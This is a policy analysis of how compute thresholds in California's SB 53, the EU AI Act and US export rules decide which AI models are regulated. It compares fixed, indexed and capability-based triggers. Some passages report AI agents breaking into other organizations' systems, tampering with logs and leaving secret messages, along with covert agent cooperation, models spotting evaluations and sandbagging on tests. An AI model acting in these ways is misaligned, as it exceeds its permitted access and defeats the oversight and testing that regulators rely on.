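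A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Nobody has reported any injuries from the break-in, or damage close to that scale, which leaves only deception.

It is less clear whether the break-in qualified as deception. The agents left secret messages and tampered with logs, and a test of hacking skill is arguably not an evaluation designed to elicit deception. But the behavior would also have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the developer has to judge first. The state thought the break-in did not meet the standard.

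SB 53's definition alone excluded the break-in. The law would also have missed it if the models were below its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but whether they were is unclear because developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, and Anthropic says it can't see other developers' figures.

SB 1047, the bill that preceded SB 53, also suggests that the definition of a reportable incident mattered most. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It had the same 10²⁶ threshold, along with a training-cost test, but it required developers to report incidents that only raised the risk of serious harm, such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the break-in. If the models were above 10²⁶, he is probably right. If California had kept SB 53's definition and lowered the threshold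 to 10²⁵, OpenAI would still have had nothing to report.

OpenAI seems to see the gap the same way. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. These changes concern when the law applies and what counts as an incident, not how much compute was used to train a model. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that California's own review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published in November, also recommends wider incident reporting.

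Other incidents were also not covered by SB 53. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

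### How many models a fixed line will cover

The EU's lower threshold has the opposite problem. According to Kumar and Manning, about 30 public models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025, while two had passed 10²⁶. A year later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the EU threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

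Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will have crossed each line by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

They start from the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That is an average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with the slower one weighted three times as heavily. They assign 40 percent of the total to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent to training later models. The rest goes to running models and to experiments. Then they divide the training compute among models of different sizes as developers did between 2017 and 2023.

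That division has a regularity that explains most of the result. Each tenfold step up in model size received about ten times as much compute in total. Since each model at the higher step also needs ten times as much, every tenfold band contains roughly the same number of models. So

new models above the line in a year ≈ models per band × log₁₀(largest run ÷ line)

Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year in the top band. If the largest run of 2025 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, about 22 new models pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, 32 in 2026, 42 in 2027 and 51 in 2028. Adding the 30 that already existed gives about 177, close to the published median. The number of new models rises by about ten each year because the largest runs keep growing while the threshold stays fixed.

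The same shortcut gives roughly 85 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2026, and roughly 25 above 10²⁶. The 10²⁶ figure is especially uncertain because the trend is based on outsiders' compute estimates, and Anthropic has said such estimates were too high for its own models.

Some of these models fall outside the law. The EU's rules don't apply to a model that a Chinese company releases only in China, and it is unclear whether they cover image and video generators. But the forecast leaves out companies that may take on duties by modifying someone else's model. Kumar and Manning's data also cover only notable models, such as those that researchers cite often or that cost more than $1 million to train, so they probably undercount models far below the frontier. Even so, European officials should expect to supervise several times as many models in 2028 as in 2025 if the threshold stays the same.

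### The dispute over a federal line at 10²⁵

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Anthropic has drafted a bill, and Politico obtained a confidential copy. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures. Much of the argument has been about which models the rules would cover.

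David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the draft in October for treating models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation, Sacks argued that the threshold is about 100 times below the leading runs, which take roughly 10²⁷ FLOP (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He said rich laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of complying with safety rules more easily than small rivals can.

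Sacks is probably right about the largest runs. Outsiders' guesses for Anthropic's Mythos also come to about 10²⁷. But four days after he spoke, McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models had used less than 10²⁶. Some models at the frontier of capability therefore used less than ten times the compute of a 10²⁵ threshold, and a 10²⁶ threshold misses them. Sacks wants the rules to apply to true frontier companies, but the higher threshold would exempt most of the models that Anthropic, one of those companies, released in 2026.

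Sacks's concern for start-ups is weaker if the rules also have a size test. Anthropic recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. If a federal law exempted companies below some level of revenue, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties, a start-up could train a model above 10²⁵ and bear little of the compliance cost. Without such a test, Sacks would have a stronger case, since a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs about $7 million by Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

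Kumar and Manning estimate that lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered 15 times as many models in April 2025. They forecast that by the end of 2028 it would only roughly double the number, from 81 to 165. That is a real increase in the burden on smaller developers, but most Silicon Valley companies don't train models that large.

Many more companies fine-tune open models that others trained, and a law could cover them if it counted the original developer's compute as theirs. SB 53 avoids this by counting only the compute that a company has used or intends to use itself. A federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ and loose wording about whose compute counts could cover many start-ups, so the wording may matter more to them than the threshold.

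McCandlish says the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. An efficient developer would have more strong models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. That counts against the suspicion that Anthropic chose the number to hurt its rivals, but it doesn't address Sacks's objection that large companies can afford rules that small ones can't.

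### Too high to mark danger, too low to mark the frontier

Sacks wants the compute threshold to identify the companies at the front of the field, while Anthropic wants it to identify models capable enough to need oversight, even if other models have used far more compute. In 2023 one threshold could serve both purposes tolerably well, because only the leading companies had models that capable. Since then, better methods have reduced the compute needed to reach a given capability, while larger budgets have raised the compute the leaders use.

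The next table shows where each threshold would need to be in December 2026 to keep serving each purpose. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, and that the largest runs have grown from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 to 10²⁷.

| Threshold set in 2023 | Compared with the largest run of 2023 | To mark the same capability now | To mark the same distance from the frontier now |
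|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10²⁵ | one-fifth | 4 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| US order, 10²⁶ | twice | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁷ |

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is now more than 20 times too high to mark the capability it marked in 2023, and 20 times too low to mark the same distance from the frontier. Different assumptions would change these figures but not the direction of either error. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 14 months, the threshold for the 2023 capability would now be about 1.7 × 10²⁴, still well below 10²⁵. If the largest training runs used only 3 × 10²⁶, the threshold for the same distance from the frontier would be 6 × 10²⁵, still well above the current one.

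California's compute threshold was out of date as a marker of capability when the state adopted it. SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold as the October 2023 executive order, but Newsom signed it 23 months later. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, developers could by then reach the capability that threshold represented when the order came out with about a seventh of the compute.

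Lowering or raising the EU's threshold would cause problems. A threshold of 4 × 10²³ FLOP would cover runs that cost about $300,000 on Heim and Koessler's figures, which some universities could afford. Raising it to 2 × 10²⁶ would exempt most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some at the frontier.

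## Tying a compute threshold to an index

Legislators could write a rule that recalculates the threshold automatically, much as a pension formula follows prices. Heim and Koessler point out that the US order and the EU's Act each set a fixed number instead, which officials were supposed to update. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from the AI developer Cohere, recommends dynamic thresholds and clearer rules for counting FLOP. But an automatic rule needs an index, and the candidates move in opposite directions. The compute needed for a given capability falls as methods improve, while the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing.

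### Whether the threshold should fall or rise

Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold must fall as fast as algorithmic efficiency rises to keep marking the same capability. They treat that pace as an upper limit, because regulators care about risk, and the risk from a given capability can shrink. For example, software companies might use a model that finds security flaws to fix them before attackers exploit them. But if the world becomes more vulnerable, for instance because would-be attackers multiply faster than defenses improve, the threshold should fall faster than efficiency rises.

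Heim and Koessler give two reasons for raising the threshold. First, regulators cover some models because they might be risky, so if testing shows that models of a certain size are harmless, regulators can raise the threshold. Second, cheaper chips bring more start-ups and universities above any fixed number of FLOP. Heim and Koessler admit that raising the threshold for the second reason means accepting more risk, because the price of chips doesn't change what a training run of a given size can produce.

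Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the rule is for. If the rule targets a danger, such as models that could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as that capability takes less compute to reach, regardless of how much compute the leading developers use. If it targets the leading developers, because their models are usually the first with new capabilities, the threshold should rise with the size of their training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes the second view and describes 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold that should rise over time so that it affects only a few systems.

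Proposals for international agreements are mostly meant to prevent a danger, and some of their thresholds are very low. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numerical thresholds. Their limits for an outright ban range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the strictest would license or monitor runs above 10²² FLOP. A run of 10²² FLOP costs about $7,000 at Heim and Koessler's price for compute.

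The EU AI Act gives reasons both to raise and to lower its compute threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read "the most advanced models" as a moving group, which implies that the threshold should rise with the frontier. But the Act also tells the Commission to take account of algorithmic improvements when it updates the threshold, and those are a reason to lower it.

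### Following algorithmic efficiency

An efficiency-indexed threshold falls in proportion to measured progress:

threshold now = original threshold × (efficiency at the start ÷ efficiency now)

If efficiency doubles every eight months, an indexed threshold that started at 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 would fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ by December 2026. The law would have to name a measure of efficiency. *The Closing Window* gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Over the same 38 months, the low end would take the threshold to about 3 × 10²⁴ and the high end to about 2 × 10²⁰, an amount of computation a single A100 chip can perform in nine days. The high-end figure is not credible, because many methods that save compute in large runs save much less in small ones, but the choice of measure would still determine who has to comply.

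The choice of statistic also matters. A regulator who wanted to catch every model with a given test score would have to index the threshold to the 8,000-fold fall in the least compute used, which Mertens and colleagues report, not the 50-fold fall among major developers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes checking the threshold against tests of known capabilities. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP passed a test that had previously taken 10²⁵, for instance, the regulator would know the threshold was out of date.

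The regulator could instead leave the threshold at 10²⁶ and adjust each developer's compute:

duties apply if training compute × the developer's efficiency relative to 2023 > 10²⁶

A developer with 30 times the efficiency of 2023 would be covered at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, since 30 × 5 × 10²⁴ = 1.5 × 10²⁶. One with ten times the efficiency would not be covered until 10²⁵ FLOP. This version accounts for the large differences in efficiency between developers, but it is a threshold in effective compute, which Heim and Koessler recommend against using for regulation.

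Heim and Koessler give several practical reasons for not yet basing thresholds on effective compute. Researchers haven't agreed which measure of performance to use, or whether to take it before or after fine-tuning. Loss is smooth and easy to measure but a poor guide to what a model can do, while scores on capability tests are more relevant but can jump suddenly. Developers could also make a model underperform on a test (sandbagging). Effective compute can't be calculated until after training, and outsiders could check it only with access to trade secrets. They suggest that with more research it might become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, calculated from a standard basket of tests.

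An index built from training runs would also miss gains made while a model is in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the examples of letting a model reason at length and picking the best of many answers. Either can change what a model can do without further training.

### Announcing the cuts in advance

The EU's carbon market has a schedule of annual cuts, and a legislature could do the same for compute:

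threshold after n cuts = original threshold × (1 − cut)ⁿ

Suppose the law had halved the threshold every October. Three cuts would have brought it from 10²⁶ down to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026. This schedule would require no measurement, and a developer planning a run for 2028 would know which rules will apply. But if efficiency doubles every eight months, the threshold would be 3.4 times too high in December 2026 to match the capability level it originally marked, and almost seven times too high by December 2028.

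The US government published a schedule of this kind in January 2025, but its limits rose over time and applied to chips. BIS, the Commerce Department office that controls exports, limited how much computing power approved data-center companies could install in most countries (BIS 2025). The limit rose every quarter at first and was to be eight times as high in 2027 as in early 2025. BIS chose the figures to keep these companies about 12 months behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. It published three years of limits so that companies could plan, left later years open, and promised annual reviews. The 12-month lag depended on a forecast of how fast the leading clusters would grow, and the limits would not have adjusted automatically if the forecast had been wrong.

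### Following the largest training run

A frontier-relative threshold moves with the leaders:

threshold = chosen share × largest training run so far

Heim and Koessler mention two versions, one at the level of the largest run and one at a tenth of that level. If the largest run in December 2026 is 10²⁷ FLOP, the lower threshold would be 10²⁶, which happens to match the number in the 2023 order. A tenth of the largest run of 2023 was 5 × 10²⁴, so the lower threshold would have risen 20-fold.

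A threshold tied to the largest training run would cover roughly the same number of new models each year. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest run from 2025 to 2028. Under a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the yearly number would more than double over the same period. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) also describes a link to the largest runs as a way to keep the number of regulated models manageable.

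Legislators could get the same effect by covering a fixed number of models, say the 15 with the most training compute. But a company could then push its rivals off the list by releasing several large versions of one model.

Indexing the threshold to the largest training run would keep coverage steady but exempt increasingly large models. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run will reach 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2028, twice the largest run of 2026. The rule would then exempt new models trained with more compute and better methods than any model that exists now. A model that was the largest at its release would fall below the threshold after about 18 months, so the law would have to state whether its developer's duties lapse even if millions of people still use it.

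A single company can also move a threshold that is indexed to the largest run. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, and a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The threshold rises from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and companies whose largest models fall in between are no longer covered, though they have changed nothing. Using the average of the five largest runs from different companies would reduce this effect. It would not fix the more serious problem that compute no longer identifies the frontier very well. A threshold of a tenth of the largest run would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier.

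### A limit in dollars

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, combined its compute threshold with a training cost of $100 million, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites as an alternative to counting FLOP. A cost limit is indexed to the price of compute, whether or not legislators think of it that way:

threshold in FLOP = dollar limit × FLOP per dollar

At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and $70 million buys about 10²⁶. If better chips double FLOP per dollar every two years, a $70 million limit would correspond to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP after 38 months. The legal research group LawAI notes that the final draft of SB 1047 contained no way of updating its thresholds apart from an adjustment for inflation. That adjustment would have raised the limit in FLOP further.

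A cost limit protects universities and start-ups better than any of the other rules, and it doesn't need an index of algorithmic progress. But it moves in the wrong direction for a rule aimed at a danger, because the compute it allows rises while the compute that a capability needs falls. The cost of a run is also open to dispute, since a company that designs its own chips pays much less than one that rents them. SB 1047 addressed this by valuing compute at average cloud prices, which match neither company's actual spending.

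### Following the best open-weight model

The January 2025 export rule also covered AI models, and it included the only index that any government has written into a compute threshold. BIS required a license to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt. So was any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". In effect,

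threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and the compute needed to match the best open-weight model

BIS reasoned that a hostile government has no motive to steal the weights of a closed model if it can download a better one. The AI Safety Institute (a government testing body) and the Department of Energy were to determine which open model was strongest. An exporter could classify its own model using their published guidance, or ask BIS for a ruling.

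This threshold could only rise, and probably quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) estimates that open-weight models take only a few months to catch up with closed ones. On that estimate, the rule would have controlled little more than the closed models of the last few months. Unlike the other rising thresholds, this one fits the aim of limiting danger, because controlling a model achieves little once a stronger one is free to everybody. That argument works for export licenses and theft, but not for safety testing or incident reports, since a company can still cause harm with a model weaker than the best open one.

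The wording leaves unclear whose training methods count. BIS believed that closed developers had secret methods that gave them more capability from the same compute. Suppose the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and a closed developer could match it with 1.5 × 10²⁶ but trains a stronger model with 2 × 10²⁶. The stronger model is exempt if the agencies set the threshold at 3 × 10²⁶ but needs a license if they set it at 1.5 × 10²⁶. To use the lower figure, the agencies would have to know how efficient the closed developer is.

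An average of benchmarks can also hide the abilities that matter most. A closed model could trail the best open one in general knowledge and mathematics and still be much better at designing viruses. The Trump administration abandoned the rule, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* lists as defunct, so it is unknown how the agencies would have handled such cases.

### The same starting point under each rule

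Every rule in the table starts in October 2023. The table assumes that efficiency doubles every eight months, that FLOP per dollar doubles every two years, and that the largest run uses 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026, with this figure growing 4.5-fold a year after that.

| Rule | October 2023 | December 2026 | December 2028 | New models covered per year at the 2026 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 15 |
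| Efficiency index | 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ | 36 |
| Halved every October | 10²⁶ | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 29 |
| Tenth of the largest run | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 15 |
| Fixed cost of $70 million | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 8 |
| Link to the best open-weight model | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ or more | 10²⁶ or more | 15 or fewer |

(The last column multiplies 15 models per tenfold band by the number of bands between the threshold and the largest run. It probably undercounts for the lower thresholds, because Kumar and Manning's data leave out many smaller models.)

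The threshold set by the efficiency index and the one set at a tenth of the largest run differ 27-fold in December 2026 and more than 4,000-fold two years later. A legislature that picked an index without deciding on its aim could therefore miss almost everyone it meant to regulate, or regulate many people it didn't intend to.

### When an efficiency index beats a schedule

The economists' condition for emissions targets can help compare an efficiency index with a schedule. None of the economists wrote about AI, and the extension below does not come from any published source.

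A schedule already allows for the progress that planners expect, so an index is useful only for surprises. Let a be the number of doublings by which true efficiency exceeds the forecast, and m the number by which the index shows it exceeding the forecast. Under the schedule, the threshold is off by a. Under the index, it is off by a − m. As with emissions and GDP, the index does better only if

ρ > σm ÷ (2σa)

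where σm and σa are the typical sizes of the two surprises and ρ is the correlation between them. If the true surprise is typically one doubling and the measured one is 1.5, the correlation must exceed 0.75. If the measured surprise is typically two doublings or more, no correlation is high enough.

If an index equals true efficiency plus random error, it tracks efficiency better than a preset schedule only when its typical error is smaller than the typical gap between true efficiency and the schedule. Ho and colleagues' estimate of a halving time of 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3, gives a rough idea of the error. Over 38 months, the interval runs from 2.7 to 8.4 halvings, which implies a typical error of about one and a half. Mertens and colleagues' later estimate of seven months implies 5.4 halvings over the same period, about 0.9 more than the 4.5 implied by the older estimate.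 A schedule based on the older trend would therefore have come closer to true efficiency than an index with that much error.

This is a weak test because it includes only one surprise and the later estimate has its own errors. It also ends in early 2025, before the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which is the kind of break in trend that a schedule can't account for in advance. But an annual index would probably do worse than the calculation suggests, because Ho and colleagues' method can't measure progress over short periods.

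Partial indexing looks better than full indexing or none. With a typical surprise of 0.9 doublings and a typical error of 1.5, the best rule adjusts the threshold for about a quarter of any measured surprise. Suppose the schedule allows for three doublings by December 2026 and the index shows five. Full indexing would put the threshold at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adjusting for a quarter of the surprise would put it at 9 × 10²⁴, a modest cut from the scheduled 1.25 × 10²⁵.

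A frontier-relative threshold does much better on the same test. Regulators can require developers to report their largest training runs, so the measurement error should be small, while forecasts of those runs could easily be wrong by a factor of several. If the aim is to keep pace with the leading developers, an index is probably better than a schedule.

### Secret methods and influence over the index

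Researchers usually estimate algorithmic efficiency from models whose developers have published enough detail, so the estimates leave out the leading companies' best methods. A developer ten times as efficient as the index assumes could stay just under the threshold while training a model with ten times the effective compute the regulator intended to allow. The indexed threshold would therefore be loosest for the developers that regulators most want to watch, unless they were already above it for other reasons.

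Developers could also influence the index by choosing what to publish. A company whose models sit just below the threshold would want it to fall slowly and could withhold its results. A company whose models are all far above the threshold could publish an efficient small run, lowering the threshold enough to cover smaller rivals without adding to its own obligations. No such index exists, so there is no evidence that anyone has tried this, but Sacks already accuses Anthropic of proposing rules that favor large companies.

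A regulator could avoid some of these problems by running the index itself. It could repeat Patel and Han's experiment every year, training small models with the latest published methods and data. Each run of 10¹⁹ FLOP would cost about $7 at Heim and Koessler's price, though the staff would cost far more. Companies could not easily manipulate this index, but it would still reflect only public methods, and only their performance in small runs.

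### What a falling threshold reaches

A threshold that falls as efficiency improves eventually covers people whom legislators never meant to regulate. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists sparing small companies, universities and individual researchers as an advantage of compute thresholds. An efficiency index loses that advantage in a few years, because it lowers a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁴ by early 2028. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $700,000, which a well-funded laboratory can afford.

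Indexing can also bring specialized models under the threshold's coverage. ESM3, a protein-design model, used about 10²⁴ FLOP. If the EU had indexed its 10²⁵ threshold from October 2023, it would have fallen to ESM3's level in January 2026. Some people would welcome that. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could already designate the model on other grounds, such as its use of biological sequences and its leading position in protein design.

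But the index would have covered ESM3 for a poor reason, because progress in language models is weak evidence of how much compute a dangerous protein model needs. Heim and Koessler note that specialized biological tools take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models and depend more on data quality. They also note that researchers know much less about how these tools improve with scale. The 2023 US order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. An index for those models would need its own measurements, and hardly any exist.

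A floor, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, would protect small developers by limiting how far the threshold could fall. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of regulation altogether. Once the threshold reached the floor, it would drift away from the capability it was supposed to mark, just as a fixed one does. Where to put the floor depends on how dangerous a model trained for less than $1 million can be, which can't be determined from a count of operations.

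## Triggers based on capability or on the developer

Finding out how dangerous a small model can be requires testing it. A capability trigger is a rule that applies when tests show that a model can do a specified thing, such as break into a well-defended computer network. If better training methods let a developer reach that capability with a tenth of the compute, the rule still applies because the model passes the same test. Other proposals base duties on the size of the company that made the model instead of on the model itself.

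### Red lines in company policies

AI companies adopted capability triggers before legislatures did. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), Painter, policy director at METR, describes safety policies in which companies set conditional red lines, which require stronger security or other safeguards if a model turns out to have a certain skill.

One of Anthropic's capability thresholds is the ability to substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the safeguards for that threshold to its model Claude Opus 4 because the company's tests could no longer rule out this ability, though it had not established that the model had it.

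California has written a version of this into law. According to an early California State Assembly analysis, a committee amended SB 53 to require developers to state their capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeded one. Under the final act, large developers must describe such thresholds in their safety frameworks, but each company chooses its own, and the requirement covers only models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

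*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the US government set the levels instead. Federal agencies and national laboratories would sort models by hazard, as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities, and each level would require its own safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The federal government already restricts AI models based on their capabilities, though no statute specifies how. In 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit a preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess the model. Earlier it had told Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The White House then announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but did not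 publish it, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't check which test results lead to a restriction, or whether every company faces the same standard.

Three bills in Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of AI models, and would let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Under the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, government testers would work inside the companies and examine models before any internal or external use. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent organizations for the tests. The SAFE draft would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, or limit the inputs to development. Compute is one of those inputs, so a law based on capability could still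 limit compute.

### The EU's other criteria

According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an annex to the EU AI Act lets the European Commission consider several factors when deciding whether to designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk: the number of parameters, the size of the training data, the cost or duration of training, the energy used, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, and the model's reach in the European market. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users counts as having high reach. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that the numerical criteria miss.

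Most of these triggers are no better than compute at keeping up with progress. Parameters, energy and training cost are inputs, and better methods reduce the amount of each that a given capability needs. Evaluations and reach are not inputs. Reach measures how many people a failure could affect, which matters if businesses come to depend on a model, but it is a poor guide to the risk of misuse. A popular chatbot of modest ability would have high reach, while a much stronger model that a company uses only internally would have no registered users. Developers of open-weight models may not know how many people use their models.

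### A single score for general capability

Legislators could also tie duties to a score that combines many tests. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from Epoch AI. Epoch borrows a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that

expected score on a test = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all three together from a large table of results, in which most models have taken only some of the tests. The C it finds for each model, on a rescaled range, is the model's ECI.

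Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a sharpness of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50 percent, and one at 155 should score 73 percent. A harder test can be added to the index later, as long as some models have taken both the new test and the older ones, so the scale remains usable after individual tests become too easy.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post from November 2026, proposed that AI companies commit to devoting a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach an ECI of 205, and a larger share as capability rises further. The post bases the 25 percent figure on nuclear power, where safety often makes up 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost.

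The number 205 comes from comparing Chernobyl with a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the costliest AI attack so far. The post puts the damage at $700 billion for Chernobyl and $3–6 billion for the hack. The strongest public model at the time of the hack, GPT-6 Astra, had an ECI of 169. METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete, used to double with every five-point rise in ECI. The post assumes that each five-point rise also doubles the danger. Chernobyl did 117 to 233 times as much damage as the hack, which is about seven to eight doublings, or 34 to 39 points. Adding those points to 169 gives 203 to 208.

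ptd admits that this is heavily simplified, and the result depends mostly on the weakest assumption. With damage of $5 billion from the hack, the trigger would be about 190 if danger doubled every three points, and about 240 if it doubled every ten. The AI Futures Model, a forecast the post relies on, puts AI that outperforms top human experts at about 210, so a trigger at 240 would come far too late to prepare for it. The post itself calls 25 percent close to a bad joke next to plans that would hold research to under 20 percent of compute, and defends it as a step that companies might actually accept.

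The present share is much lower. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if companies coordinated to slow down.

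The burden also depends on whether the 25 percent is a share of research compute or of total compute. If a company uses 40 percent of its compute for research and the rest to serve customers, the first is 10 percent of its total compute and the second is 25 percent, which is more than 60 percent of its research compute. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require, for example, at least 70 percent of compute to go to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else.

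An aggregate score suits a duty like this, which should grow with general ability, but it works less well for a specific danger, because a model with a mediocre average score can still be very good at finding security flaws.

### What a test can miss

Unlike training compute, a model's capability is unknown until training is under way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls this the problem of determination time. A regulator can't sensibly require a developer to handle its training data in a certain way if the developer learns only after release that the rule applies.

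Testing during training helps. A 2024 version of Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment once a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, which the company defined partly as a fourfold increase in effective compute. Under such a policy, a developer uses compute to help decide when to test a model, then uses the results to decide what to do next.

A test can also miss a skill that the model has. Heim and Koessler's estimates of the gains from later enhancements imply that a test of the bare model may understate what users will be able to do with it a few months later. A positive result is therefore much stronger evidence than a negative one. A model that breaks into the test network can break into similar networks, but one that fails may have had poor tools or too little time. Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 is a reasonable answer, but a company that must rule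 out a skill before it can omit safeguards will end up applying them to some harmless models.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. A CalMatters article carried by Pasadena Now cites an assessment in which highly advanced models could tell when they were being evaluated. A regulator has less reason to trust a good result from a model that can detect the test, particularly a test for deception, though that ability alone doesn't prove that the model hides anything.

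The company running the tests has an interest in the result too. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an earlier AI rule in New York let regulated organizations decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and very few complied. In one respect, though, capability is easier to verify than compute, because outside testers can repeat an evaluation, while checking a count of training compute requires access to the developer's or the cloud company's records.

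### Benchmarks wear out

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. A 2025 law triggered by a Tier 4 score of 50 percent would have gone from covering no models to covering all the leading ones in little over a year.

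A test hardly distinguishes between models that score near its maximum. Under the ECI formula with a sharpness of 0.2, a model whose capability is 20 points above the test's difficulty should score 98.2 percent, and one 25 points above should score 99.3 percent. The same five-point gain raises the score from 50 to 73 percent when the model's capability starts out equal to the test's difficulty. Leaked questions make this worse, because a model that has seen the answers in training scores higher than it would on ability alone.

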